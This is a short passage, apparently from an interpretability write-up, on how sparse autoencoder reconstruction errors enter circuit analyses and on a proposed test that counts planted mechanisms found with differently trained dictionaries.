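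The circuits also include the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as separate components, which are hard to interpret. An autoencoder with no features would give a very sparse circuit made entirely of these components, and it would explain nothing. Lower reconstruction error is clearly useful here because it leaves less of the computation in these components. An even more convincing test would be to give researchers dictionaries trained with different recipes and count how many planted mechanisms they find with each.
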